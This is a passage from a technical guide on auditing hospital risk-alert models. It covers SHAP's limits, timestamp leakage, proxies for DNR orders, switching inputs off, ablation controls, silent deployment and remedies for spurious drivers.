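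In clinical notes, the reviewer has to read the whole sentence around a highlighted token, because an abbreviation like "dc" can mean either "discharge" or "discontinue", as in stopping a drug. Reading every token with a large SHAP value before comparing them with a prepared list can help the reviewer notice unexpected phrases.

SHAP can't show when an entry became available, and two identical phrases will get similar values even if someone wrote one a day too late. Checking availability requires the right timestamp. In MIMIC-IV, Li and colleagues found that laboratory results became readable a median of 1.2 hours after their event time, and radiology reports 1.8 hours after. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes would produce about seven scores during the radiology delay. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to rely on storage time, which is when the entry reached the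 electronic record.

| Entry | Time that can mislead | Time to compare with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code from this stay | Admission date, or a present-on-admission flag | When the final code was stored, normally after discharge |
| Code from an earlier stay | Date of that stay | When the latest edit was stored |
| Problem-list entry | When the condition began | When someone added the entry |
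| Clinical note | When the visit took place or the author began writing | When this version of the text became readable |
| Radiology report | When the scan took place | When the report became readable |

If the hospital keeps only the last version of a note, the auditor should use the time of the last edit, because the author may have added to the text.

An entry that became readable only after the alert had to fire is leakage. The developers must remove it from training and testing, and the hospital should disregard any AUROC that depended on it. If an entry has no reliable timestamp, it is safest to treat it as unavailable. If the entry was readable in time, it isn't leakage, and the auditor next checks whether the people who receive the alert already knew the information it contains.

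## When SHAP values mislead an auditor

SHAP can divide a score only among a model's inputs. If the model picks up information that isn't itself an input, as Duke's sepsis model did with the length of a patient's record, SHAP credits the inputs that carry it.

### Causes that are not inputs

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues predicted deterioration on the adult wards of a Brisbane hospital from vital signs, demographic details and length of stay, without code status or any orders. The number of vital signs that staff had recorded ranked fourth by SHAP value, ahead of the patient's lowest oxygen level. Nurses tend to take more measurements when a patient worries them and fewer once a patient is receiving comfort care, so this count can reflect a suspicion or a care decision, but the plot shows only the count.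 Brankovic and colleagues list missing inputs, inputs that depend on each other and errors in the data among the reasons an explanation can be wrong.

Suppose a model has no DNR field but uses five inputs that always accompany a DNR order in this hospital: morphine, an antipsychotic, an anticholinergic, no recent blood tests and few recorded vital signs. Each adds 0.4 to the log-odds of death. In the background data, 10% of patients have all five and the rest have none. Raised lactate, which 20% of patients have, adds 1. For a patient with all six inputs, lactate has the largest SHAP value, 0.8, while the others get 0.36 each. Together those five contribute 1.8, the same as a single DNR field with a weight of 2 would have.

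Adding up the five values solves the problem, but only if the auditor thinks to group them. A more general check is to attach information the model never had, such as code status, ward and medical team, to each alert. The auditor can then compare the scores of patients who have similar vital signs and laboratory results but differ in code status. A large difference suggests that some inputs are proxies for the end-of-life order. The same check works for hospitals. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) points out that sites with different testing protocols can be recognisable from the tests they order, so it is worth comparing sites even when the model has no field for them.

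### Faults that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the user isn't already looking for. They planted spurious signals in the training images of classifiers, so they knew what each model relied on. In one version, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty group and trained a network to estimate bone age. In others, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on the signal if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to the group that had carried the signal in training.

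They then compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, scoring similarity so that 1 was a perfect match. For X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on models that relied on it. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on models that ignored the tag, so an auditor could easily have concluded, wrongly, that those models relied on it too. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

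An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal the fault in that situation. Their figures are a little more favourable than their conclusion. For three of the four methods, explanations from faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the explanations did differ. However, an auditor seldom has a normal version of the model to compare with.

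The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Explanations made people slightly more cautious about a faulty model but didn't help them find its fault. Participants not warned about spurious signals gave that model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with any type of explanation. Among those who were warned, only the group using a concept-based method, which tests features that the user names in advance, rejected the model, with a median of 2.

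These experiments used images and did not test SHAP, although one of the four methods was integrated gradients. Hospital inputs have names, so a DNR order at the top of a list is much easier to notice than a blurred background. A fault spread across drugs and charting habits is probably harder to notice, as the blur was. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

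An auditor can reduce the risk by asking a second reviewer who hasn't seen the list of suspects to read the full rankings.

#### Detection rates for planted shortcuts

No published study appears to have planted shortcuts in tables of hospital data and counted how many SHAP finds, so nobody knows what share of spurious drivers an audit would catch. The nearest test, *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), used gradients instead of SHAP. Its method identified 79% of planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms on unaltered datasets. The detection rate would probably be lower in hospital records, where a spurious driver can be weaker than a planted one and correlated with real illness.

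A hospital that can retrain its model could measure how often its reviewers catch spurious drivers. It would add a made-up order code that is more common among patients who had the event, retrain the model, and see whether reviewers report the code. The test would need some codes that are strongly linked to the event and some that are weakly linked, because reviewers who catch a very strong one might still miss weaker ones.

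### Plausible drivers and odd ones

Medical plausibility is a poor test of whether a driver is sound. Chi, Moghadas-Dastjerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting the Mortality*, studied a model that used Taiwanese insurance claims to predict death within 30 days for patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. Eight physicians rated the risk from the diagnoses of 402 patients, without knowing the patients' outcomes or the model's performance. The researchers then classified the records as high or low risk, once by SHAP value and once by the physicians' ratings, and each time ranked the diagnoses by how much more often they appeared in high-risk records than in low-risk ones.

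| Diagnosis | Share of high-SHAP records | Share of low-SHAP records | Rank by SHAP | Rank by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute respiratory failure | 62.4% | 1.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Sepsis | 36.8% | 0.8% | 2 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | 42.1% | 7.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Urinary tract infection | 16.5% | 10.6% | 6 | 365 |
| Hypertension | 4.5% | 1.1% | 8 | 16 |

Chi and colleagues suggest that urinary tract infection ranked so high because it often occurs alongside more dangerous conditions. Among patients with this diagnosis, 23% also had pneumonia and 19% had respiratory failure. Their explanation is reasonable, but the problem may be the ranking method rather than the model. As described, the method counts how often a diagnosis appears in high-SHAP records, so urinary tract infection could rank high by accompanying respiratory failure even if its own SHAP value were zero. An auditor who finds an odd driver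 should check that input's own SHAP values before blaming the model.

SHAP's agreement with the physicians on the top five diagnoses could mislead an auditor more than their disagreement. Those diagnoses were respiratory failure, sepsis, pneumonia, shock and acute kidney injury, and the paper treats the match as evidence that SHAP works. All five are plausible causes of death, but they come from insurance claims. If a ward alert used such codes from the current stay, an auditor who reviewed only their medical meaning would accept them, even though they would fail a check of their timestamps. The study wasn't building a ward alert, so this isn't a criticism of it.

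Chi and colleagues warn that judging a factor's plausibility after seeing it invites confirmation bias. Their design partly avoids this because the physicians gave their ratings independently of the model.

SHAP describes the model, not the causes of illness. Even if urinary tract infection had a large SHAP value of its own, this would show only that the model's score rises when the code is present, not that the infection kills these patients or that treating it would save them.

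### Equally accurate models can disagree

Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, trained four kinds of model on the same data from US intensive care patients. Each model used the worst vital signs and laboratory values from the first 24 hours. The table shows how two of those inputs affected the predicted risk of death, as estimated by SHAP.

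| Model | AUROC | High temperature | Low white cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.863 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Lowers risk | Lowers risk |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | Raises risk | Raises risk slightly |

One patient who survived had a temperature of 40.6°C. The fever was the second most important reason to predict survival in the random forest and logistic regression, but the most important reason to predict death in naive Bayes.

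Logistic regression can only give temperature a straight-line effect, so it can't capture the danger of both very high and very low values. That limit doesn't explain why the random forest and adaptive boosting, which can learn curved relationships, also linked fever to lower risk. The pattern is therefore probably in the data. It may be a sound basis for predicting deaths in these units even though it looks wrong, but it would still be a strange one for a ward alert. Naive Bayes was the closest to medical theory on both inputs but the least accurate model, so plausible drivers don't guarantee accuracy.

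SHAP correctly described four models that work differently. An auditor would be wrong to assume that a finding about one model applies to another, such as a published model of the same outcome or the previous version of the hospital's own model.

Retraining the same kind of model on the same data can change the ranking of inputs too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can at once be true to each trained model, stable across retraining, and complete (ranking every input without ties). If two inputs carry the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and the next on the second. A ranking that is true to each model then has to change between runs, and keeping it stable requires tying the two inputs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

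Their remedy is to train several models and average the SHAP values. To separate two inputs, the number of models needed is at least

$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between the inputs and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies between training runs. If the difference is 0.1 and it varies by 0.3, the auditor needs 25 models.

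Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated. That conclusion is too strong for a hospital that runs one fixed model, because retraining other models doesn't change what drives its alerts. An average over 25 models could even hide a medication that the live model happens to depend on. The result matters more when a vendor updates the model, because a DNR order can drop in the ranking even if the new version is no less influenced by end-of-life care.

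### Two methods can disagree about the same alert

In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP with Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs. They applied both methods to a neural network, and SHAP alone to a model made of decision trees. For correctly predicted deteriorations, all the explanations agreed on the top input 84% of the time, the top two 20%, and the top three less than 3%. For a model of children's readmission to hospital, agreement was 55% for the top input and less than 1% for the top two.

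Some of this disagreement comes from comparing two models as well as two methods. Some is harmless, as when one explanation lists the current oxygen level and another lists the lowest oxygen level. But an audit that counts only the top two or three inputs for each alert could reach different conclusions depending on the method.

The hospital also recorded which measurement later triggered each emergency flag, so the researchers could check whether the top input matched it.

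| Model and method | Top input matched the trigger | Predictions with length of stay or similar on top |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% |

Without the predictions in the last column, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for all three. Brankovic and colleagues treat the recorded trigger as the true cause, but the model may have relied on something else. If it predicted a fall in blood pressure mainly from a long hospital stay, a SHAP ranking with length of stay first would be correct. The 48% therefore doesn't mean that SHAP was wrong about half the alerts. But an auditor would still need to consider whether a team should rush to a bedside mostly because of how long the patient has been in hospital.

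Two explanation methods may fail in the same way, so their agreement on a driver is weak support for it. When they disagree, changing the input and rerunning the model is more informative than trying a third method.

### What happens when an input changes

In the earlier example, a DNR order had a SHAP value of 2.34, but removing it would have lowered the score by 3. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the gap between a SHAP value and the effect of a change can be much worse than this. Their theorem applies to SHAP and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the score minus the reference level. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate term for each input, each input's value depends only on that input's term.

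Suppose an auditor wants to use SHAP to tell whether a model's score would rise with a slightly faster pulse or stay the same. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a rise when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting no change. The theorem considers the worst case over all the models that might be under review, and proves that any test based only on the SHAP values has

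$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

An auditor who uses SHAP values to infer how a model responds to small changes in a patient's measurements may do no better than by guessing at random. The proof shows that a model can have any SHAP value together with any behaviour near the patient's own measurements. Suppose two models use only pulse, and a patient's pulse is 100. The first model scores 0 for every pulse from 90 to 110. The second model's score rises steadily from −1 at 90 to 1 at 110, so it is also 0 at 100. If both models average 0 over the background patients, pulse has a SHAP value of 0 in both. Yet raising the patient's pulse by five beats a minute would leave the first score unchanged and increase the second by 0.5.

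The theorem mainly assumes that the input varies continuously around the patient's value, with some background patients further away. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a different one elsewhere, as neural networks can. The theorem as stated does not cover a yes-or-no DNR order, or a regression with no interactions, where an auditor can calculate the weight from the SHAP value and the background average. Because it is a worst-case result, it also does not prove that SHAP fails for a typical hospital model.

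But the paper's experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of them tabular, and used SHAP to predict how the output would respond when one input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets.

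This is strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, but that isn't what SHAP values measure. An auditor who wants to know what a change would do can change the input and run the model again, which is also what the paper recommends. If the model's score can't change faster than a known limit $L$, the chance of detecting an effect with $n$ runs at random values is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

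where $\delta$ is how far the input may move and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in score worth detecting. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply if many inputs change together, and the paper estimates about 20,000 runs for ten. For a single yes-or-no order, one run is enough.

### When the deciding input gets a value of zero

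Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have a more basic objection, which they first set out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that even exact SHAP values can give credit to inputs that don't matter and none to inputs that do. A small example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, works with a DNR order and a raised lactate as the two inputs. The model gives these scores:

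| | Normal lactate | Raised lactate |
|---|---|---|
| No DNR order | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| DNR order | 1 | 1 |

The patient has both an end-of-life order and a raised lactate, so the score is 1. With the order, it would be 1 whatever the lactate result. Suppose half the background patients have an order, half have a raised lactate, and the two are independent. Their average score is then 0.75. Giving them all an order first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, while doing so after giving them all a raised lactate lowers it from 1.25 to 1. These two changes average to 0, so the order gets a SHAP value of 0 and lactate gets 0.25.

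The exact zero depends on that even mix, but the ranking doesn't. If 10% of background patients have an order and 20% have a raised lactate, the order's SHAP value is 0.27 and lactate's is 0.72. An auditor would still rank lactate first, although changing it would not affect this patient's score.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes five versions of the problem, including cases where an irrelevant input has the largest SHAP value. Here an input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. In the example, the order alone guarantees a score of 1, so the order is relevant and lactate is not.

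*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that SHAP measures something other than this kind of relevance, because supporters of Shapley values have promised that an input with no influence on a prediction gets a value of 0. That promise is misleading if it refers to one patient's score. But the rule behind it covers only inputs that make no difference to any of the averages SHAP compares, and lactate does make a difference when the order isn't yet fixed. The counterexample refutes a common reading of SHAP values, but the calculation is sound.

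An auditor can often find the hidden driver by looking at other patients. With the even background, a patient who has an order and a normal lactate also scores 1, but the order's SHAP value is 0.5. The order would therefore show up on a beeswarm plot even though it is invisible on the first patient's waterfall plot.

#### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's rule for dividing credit but change the value assigned to each group of inputs. In the version that the 2026 overview describes, a group's value is 1 if holding those inputs fixed guarantees the same prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives the DNR order all the credit and lactate none.

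For an alert, though, someone has to define "the same prediction". If the threshold is 0 and the only question is whether the alert fires, either an order or a raised lactate guarantees an alert, so each input gets a score of one half. This helps an auditor because it shows that removing the order would not have stopped the alert. But corrected scores are never negative, so they don't distinguish inputs that raised the risk from those that lowered it. They also don't reflect how far the risk score was above the threshold.

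The 2026 overview also compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. Across ten tabular datasets, the average similarity between the two rankings ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match for the top inputs. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems inconsistent with the 0.84, and argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. A low similarity shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which one would help an auditor find more faults.

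### SHAP as a source of suspicions

SHAP is most useful for finding things worth checking, such as the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension model. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. In an early version of this water-quality dataset, the labels came from columns that the model also used as inputs. SHAP assigned 99.7% of the total importance to those columns and modified copies of them, exposing two kinds of leakage that accuracy alone had not revealed.

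*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) scores every column with integrated gradients to find possible leaks. It calculates the scores on a simpler stand-in for the final model, so it appropriately treats them as a screening tool rather than a faithful explanation. It then measures the final model's performance again without the suspect columns to see whether removing them helps.

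A hospital auditor can treat SHAP values as reasons to open a chart or rerun the model. A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because a driver can be missing from the inputs, spread across several of them or cancelled out in a particular patient.

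## Confirming a suspected driver, correcting the model and monitoring it

To confirm a suspected driver, the auditor changes it and checks whether the alert changes too. The easiest test is to switch the input off and rerun the model, which takes seconds. Next, the auditor can compare the model's performance with and without the input, retrain the model without it, and repeat the retraining with random inputs removed as a control. Silent deployment requires the most resources and takes weeks or months. The first test will rule out many suspected drivers, so it makes sense to work in this order.

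### Switching the input off

The patient from the earlier example with a DNR order and a raised lactate has a score of −3 + 2$D$ + $L$ + $DL$ = 1. Suppose an alert fires when the score passes 0.

| Change to the record | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| Remove the DNR order | −2 | No |
| Make the lactate normal | −1 | No |
| Both changes | −3 | No |

The alert needed both inputs, although SHAP ranked the order first (2.34 against 1.24 for lactate). An auditor could accurately report that a raised lactate set off an alert only because the patient also had a DNR order. The two drops, of 3 and 2 points, add up to more than the 4 points that separate this patient from one with neither input, because each drop includes the extra point for having both. A switching test can therefore show which inputs an alert depended on, but it can't split the score between them.

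If either input alone could have set off the alert, it would still have fired with just one switched off. *Improving palliative care with deep learning* describes an early version of this test, in which the researchers deleted every occurrence of a code from a patient's record, rebuilt the model's inputs and measured the drop in the log of the predicted probability. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.946, deleting the most influential diagnosis code, a history of bladder cancer, lowered the log by only 0.0051, probably because the rest of the record held plenty of similar information. An auditor should therefore switch related inputs off together as well as separately. Rebuilding the inputs from the edited record is also good practice, since one order may feed several of them, such as a count of orders and the time since the last one.

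The right replacement value depends on the question. Changing a lactate result to normal measures the effect of the result, while deleting it also measures the effect of the doctor's decision to order the test. For inputs with no obvious alternative, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which Lundberg and colleagues later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tries three substitutes: the average value, values from random training patients, and a value estimated from the patient's other inputs. The average may match no real patient, since a DNR order is either present or absent but its average could be 0.1. Random values can create impossible patients, such as one with anaemia and a normal haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). Estimated values avoid most of these contradictions, but the method assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, which a yes-or-no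 input such as a DNR order does not.

Rescoring the whole stay is also worthwhile, because without the DNR order the alert might still have fired an hour later as the patient got worse. In that case, the order only made the alert fire earlier. For a missed event, the auditor switches off an input that lowered the score and checks whether an alert would then have fired in time.

### Comparing performance in subgroups

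The next test rescores every patient with the input switched off. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients with the same mix as before, 10% have a DNR order, 20% have a raised lactate, and the two are independent. If the model's risks are exactly right, 917 patients die.

| Patients | AUROC with the order | AUROC with the order switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| The 9,000 without an order | 0.60 | 0.60 |
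| The 1,000 with an order | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The order only helps the model rank patients with an order above patients without one. It makes no difference within either subgroup, because everyone in the subgroup has the same value, so it doesn't help a rescue team decide which of the 9,000 patients without an order to visit. A hospital could still conclude from the first row that it needs the order as a model input.

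The same comparison can be made between patients whom doctors are already treating and those they aren't, which is where the first Epic sepsis model did badly. Switching off an input that raises risk lowers scores, so fewer patients will pass the old threshold. The auditor should therefore compare sensitivity (the share of events that an alert preceded) and positive predictive value at the same number of alerts.

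Rescoring is a slightly unfair test of the model, because its other weights were fitted with the order included. Retraining the model without the order is a fairer test.

### Retraining, and how a proxy replaces a deleted input

Ablation means removing an input, retraining the model and measuring what changes. It can mislead when another input carries the same information. In the earlier example hospital, where DNR and morphine orders always go together, developers who delete $D$ from the model −3 + 2$D$ and retrain it can end up with −3 + 2$M$. The scores don't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.65 and the same alerts fire. An auditor might conclude that the DNR order had never mattered. If the developers delete both orders, the model has no information left and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

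An unchanged AUROC can therefore mean that the deleted input did nothing or that other inputs took its place. To find out which, the auditor can train a small model to predict the deleted order from the remaining inputs. If it predicts the order almost perfectly, deleting the column removed very little information. The developers can then remove the strongest proxies and try again. There is no natural stopping point, because age and organ failure also help to predict who has a DNR order, and they belong in the model. It seems reasonable to remove records of care decisions, such as morphine infusions and palliative consultations, and keep signs of illness.

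A fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease*, AUROC fell to 0.811 without DNR status and palliative care, which means the remaining inputs couldn't fully replace them.

#### Removing random inputs as a control

Retraining can change a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the suspected driver. Training may involve chance, and removing almost any group of inputs loses some information. The control is to retrain the model repeatedly, each time removing a different random set of inputs, equal in number to the suspected ones. The random inputs should be about as common as the suspected ones, since removing a code that only three patients have will rarely affect performance.

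If the auditor does this 19 times and the suspects are no different from the random inputs, the suspects will cause the largest of the 20 drops only 5% of the time. The AuditBERT-Discharge study did not include this control.

Inputs to hospital models can overlap so much that removing many of them barely changes performance. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest, unplanned intubation and similar events in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The full model had 550 inputs, 335 of them about medications, and detected 73% of 99 events between one and 24 hours ahead. A version with 12 inputs detected 69%, not significantly fewer. With only 99 events, the study could have missed a real difference, and the smaller versions had significantly lower AUROCs in the team's earlier study of past data. Still, a hospital could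 delete dozens of medication inputs from a model like this, see no change in performance, and learn nothing about whether they had been driving alerts, so rescoring individual alerts would be more informative.

### Models that people can read directly

A hospital that can retrain its model can also fit one whose workings are visible without SHAP. A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up their heights:

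$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_1$ is the curve for the first input, $x_1$. An input's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at this patient's value minus the curve's average height over the background, so one curve shows the effect of every possible result.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, used these curves to look for traces of treatment in death rates. The data included three versions of a Boston intensive care database, the latest with 76,540 hospital stays. The researchers looked for sudden jumps in risk by comparing how well a jump and a straight line across it fitted the data. They also searched for peaks, where risk rises and then falls as a measurement gets worse. They ignored dips because a dip usually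 marks the healthy range. They fitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to see which features were reliable.

Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 mEq/L. In all three versions of the database, the risk of death rose as sodium passed 145, began to fall at 150, and was lower above 155 than at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150, so the risk probably fell because they treated severe cases more aggressively than milder ones. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, risk in the latest data was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis increased at 3 and again at 6.

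These are asthma-like patterns, in which good treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe. The treatment records make this explanation more convincing than the curves alone would, but they don't prove it. Some patients with very high creatinine are on regular dialysis for long-term kidney failure, so the same reading may be less alarming in them than in someone whose kidneys have just failed. The researchers acknowledge that chronic kidney disease complicates the interpretation, and that causal claims need prospective studies.

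They also say that any accurate model trained on these data will have learned that severe sodium excess is less risky than moderate excess. That goes too far, since Stenwig and colleagues' four models learned different things about fever from the same patients. An auditor who finds a peak in a readable model should treat it only as a reason to suspect one in the live model. To check, the auditor can raise the sodium in a patient's record from 140 to 160 in small steps and see whether the live model's score dips after 150. If it does, the model may miss patients who need urgent treatment.

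The developers can edit a readable model by redrawing the curve, but Lasko and colleagues' objection to editing the asthma term applies here too. The new curve would be a guess about what happens to patients without treatment, which the data don't show.

### Silent deployment

*The silent trial* describes an extreme failure revealed by a silent deployment. A model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 in development and 0.50 in its silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

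#### City of Hope

Throughout 2020, City of Hope, a cancer centre in southern California, silently ran a model that predicts death within 90 days. It began showing the model's alerts to staff in February 2021. In *Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows*, Roberts, Rossi and Zachariah describe four tools that use the model. Two of them show the six factors that contributed most to the patient's score, based on SHAP values.

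One tool prompts hospital doctors to arrange a goals-of-care conversation. Before it launched, haematologists objected that the model might overestimate risk for patients having a bone marrow transplant or CAR-T therapy (treatment with modified immune cells), because their blood results vary a great deal around the time of treatment. In the silent run, the model did perform worse for these patients, so the hospital excluded anyone within a month of either treatment. The suspicion confirmed here came from clinicians who knew the patients, not from SHAP.

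Another tool prompts social workers to help patients complete an advance directive, which records the care they would want. Based on the silent run, the hospital chose a threshold that should have given a positive predictive value of about 50%. In the first eight months after launch, it was 38%, although the AUROC had barely changed. Roberts and colleagues attribute this partly to a lower death rate, which was 15% in the silent run and 9.8% afterwards. A short calculation suggests that the death rate could explain the whole difference. If $p$ is the share of patients who have the event, $s$ is the sensitivity, and $f$ is the share of patients without the event who still set off an alert, then

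$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

A positive predictive value of 50% when $p$ is 0.15 means that $s$ is 5.7 times $f$. If that ratio stays the same and $p$ falls to 0.098, the positive predictive value falls to 38%. An auditor who saw only the drop in predictive value might have looked for a faulty input.

Staff behaviour then changed the results again, in a way that a silent run could not have measured. The alert appeared only when a social worker opened the patient's chart, which happened for 61% of the stays the model flagged. Social workers gave priority to the sickest patients, so the alerts they saw had a positive predictive value of 44%, but sensitivity fell from 48.8% to 34.1%.

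#### What to record during a silent run

For each alert, the auditor should save the score, the SHAP values, the inputs exactly as the model received them, and how old each input was. In the Philadelphia study, the software used the last saved data when a request for new data failed. A SHAP plot of such an alert would look normal even if the pulse that raised the score was out of date.

The number of alerts matters too. Tweedy and colleagues blocked repeat alerts for 12 hours, yet only 4% of alerts were followed by an event one to 24 hours later. They suggest showing lower-risk predictions on a display or at team meetings and actively notifying staff only about the highest-risk patients.

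Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers conduct these trials and what they measure. A silent trial can't show whether the alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step towards studies that measure patient outcomes, ideally randomised trials.

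### Choosing a remedy

If the tests confirm a spurious driver, the hospital can deal with it in several ways. In the table, sensitivity and positive predictive value refer to the patients who remain eligible for alerts, unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | When it fits | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who is eligible | The response is wrong for a group, or the model performs badly in it | No alerts for events in the excluded group | Falls if the excluded patients often had the event; may rise if their scores were unreliable |
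| Drop the input and its close proxies | The input doesn't serve the purpose, but the outcome is the right one | Usually falls at the same number of alerts | Usually falls at the same number of alerts |
| Use only data from before the decision | The input leaks the outcome or repeats a suspicion | Usually falls, because earlier prediction is harder | Usually falls, for the same reason |
| Redefine the outcome | The model counts events that the alert isn't meant to prevent | May rise for the events that matter | Tends to fall, because fewer patients have the event |
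| Suppress the alert once treatment has begun | The alert is accurate but tells staff nothing new | Falls if a treated patient gets worse again | Often falls, because many of the suppressed alerts were true |
| Keep the driver and document it | The people who receive the alert can use the information | No change | No change |

Most of these remedies make the usual statistics look worse, even when they make the alert more useful. The table shows how much worse for the 10,000 patients from the subgroup test. In the last two rows, the alert fires for every eligible patient with a raised lactate.

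| Version | Alerts | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold 0 | 200 | 73% | 16% of 917 deaths |
| DNR order dropped | 2,000 | 18% | 39% of 917 deaths |
| Patients with an order not eligible | 1,800 | 12% | 39% of the 556 deaths among eligible patients |

The original version fires only for patients who have both an order and a raised lactate. Once the order is removed from the model, no score reaches the old threshold, so the hospital has to set a lower one and accept many more alerts. If staff could handle only 200, the model could not distinguish among the 2,000 patients with a raised lactate. A random 200 of them would include about 36 who die, compared with 146 in the original version. That is a real loss, but all 146 had DNR orders, and a rescue may have been the wrong response for many of them.

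#### Changing eligibility

In *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission*, Deschepper, Waegeman and colleagues (2020) used diagnosis codes marked as present on admission to predict death among 34,671 patients at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. Leaving out the 1,063 patients with a DNR or palliative care code lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.879 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.404 to 0.248.

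The paper's counts imply that the excluded 3% of patients accounted for at least 39% of the deaths, and these were probably the easiest deaths to predict. The new model may therefore be no worse than the old one at ranking everyone else, despite the large apparent loss in performance. A fair comparison would test both models on the 33,608 patients who remained. Deschepper and colleagues argue that a warning system should leave out the excluded patients because their high risk is already obvious. That suits a model meant to find unexpected deaths, but for a ward alert it is safer to exclude only patients in comfort care.

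After the exclusion, cardiac arrest became the most important input. Any correction can bring a new driver to the top of the ranking, and the auditor has to review that one too.

#### Dropping inputs or using earlier data

Lasko and colleagues expect a model to lose performance whenever developers remove information that its other inputs don't duplicate. They warn that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could be disastrous, because so much of the record depends on local practice. This is a good reason to remove only inputs that have failed a specific test.

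Using earlier data keeps more of the record. For example, the developers train the model only on what was available before the first antibiotic order, so it can't learn from the order or its consequences. But on a live ward the model will also score patients who have already had antibiotics, and its training data includes nothing from patients at that stage. The simplest solution is to stop scoring these patients for this alert.

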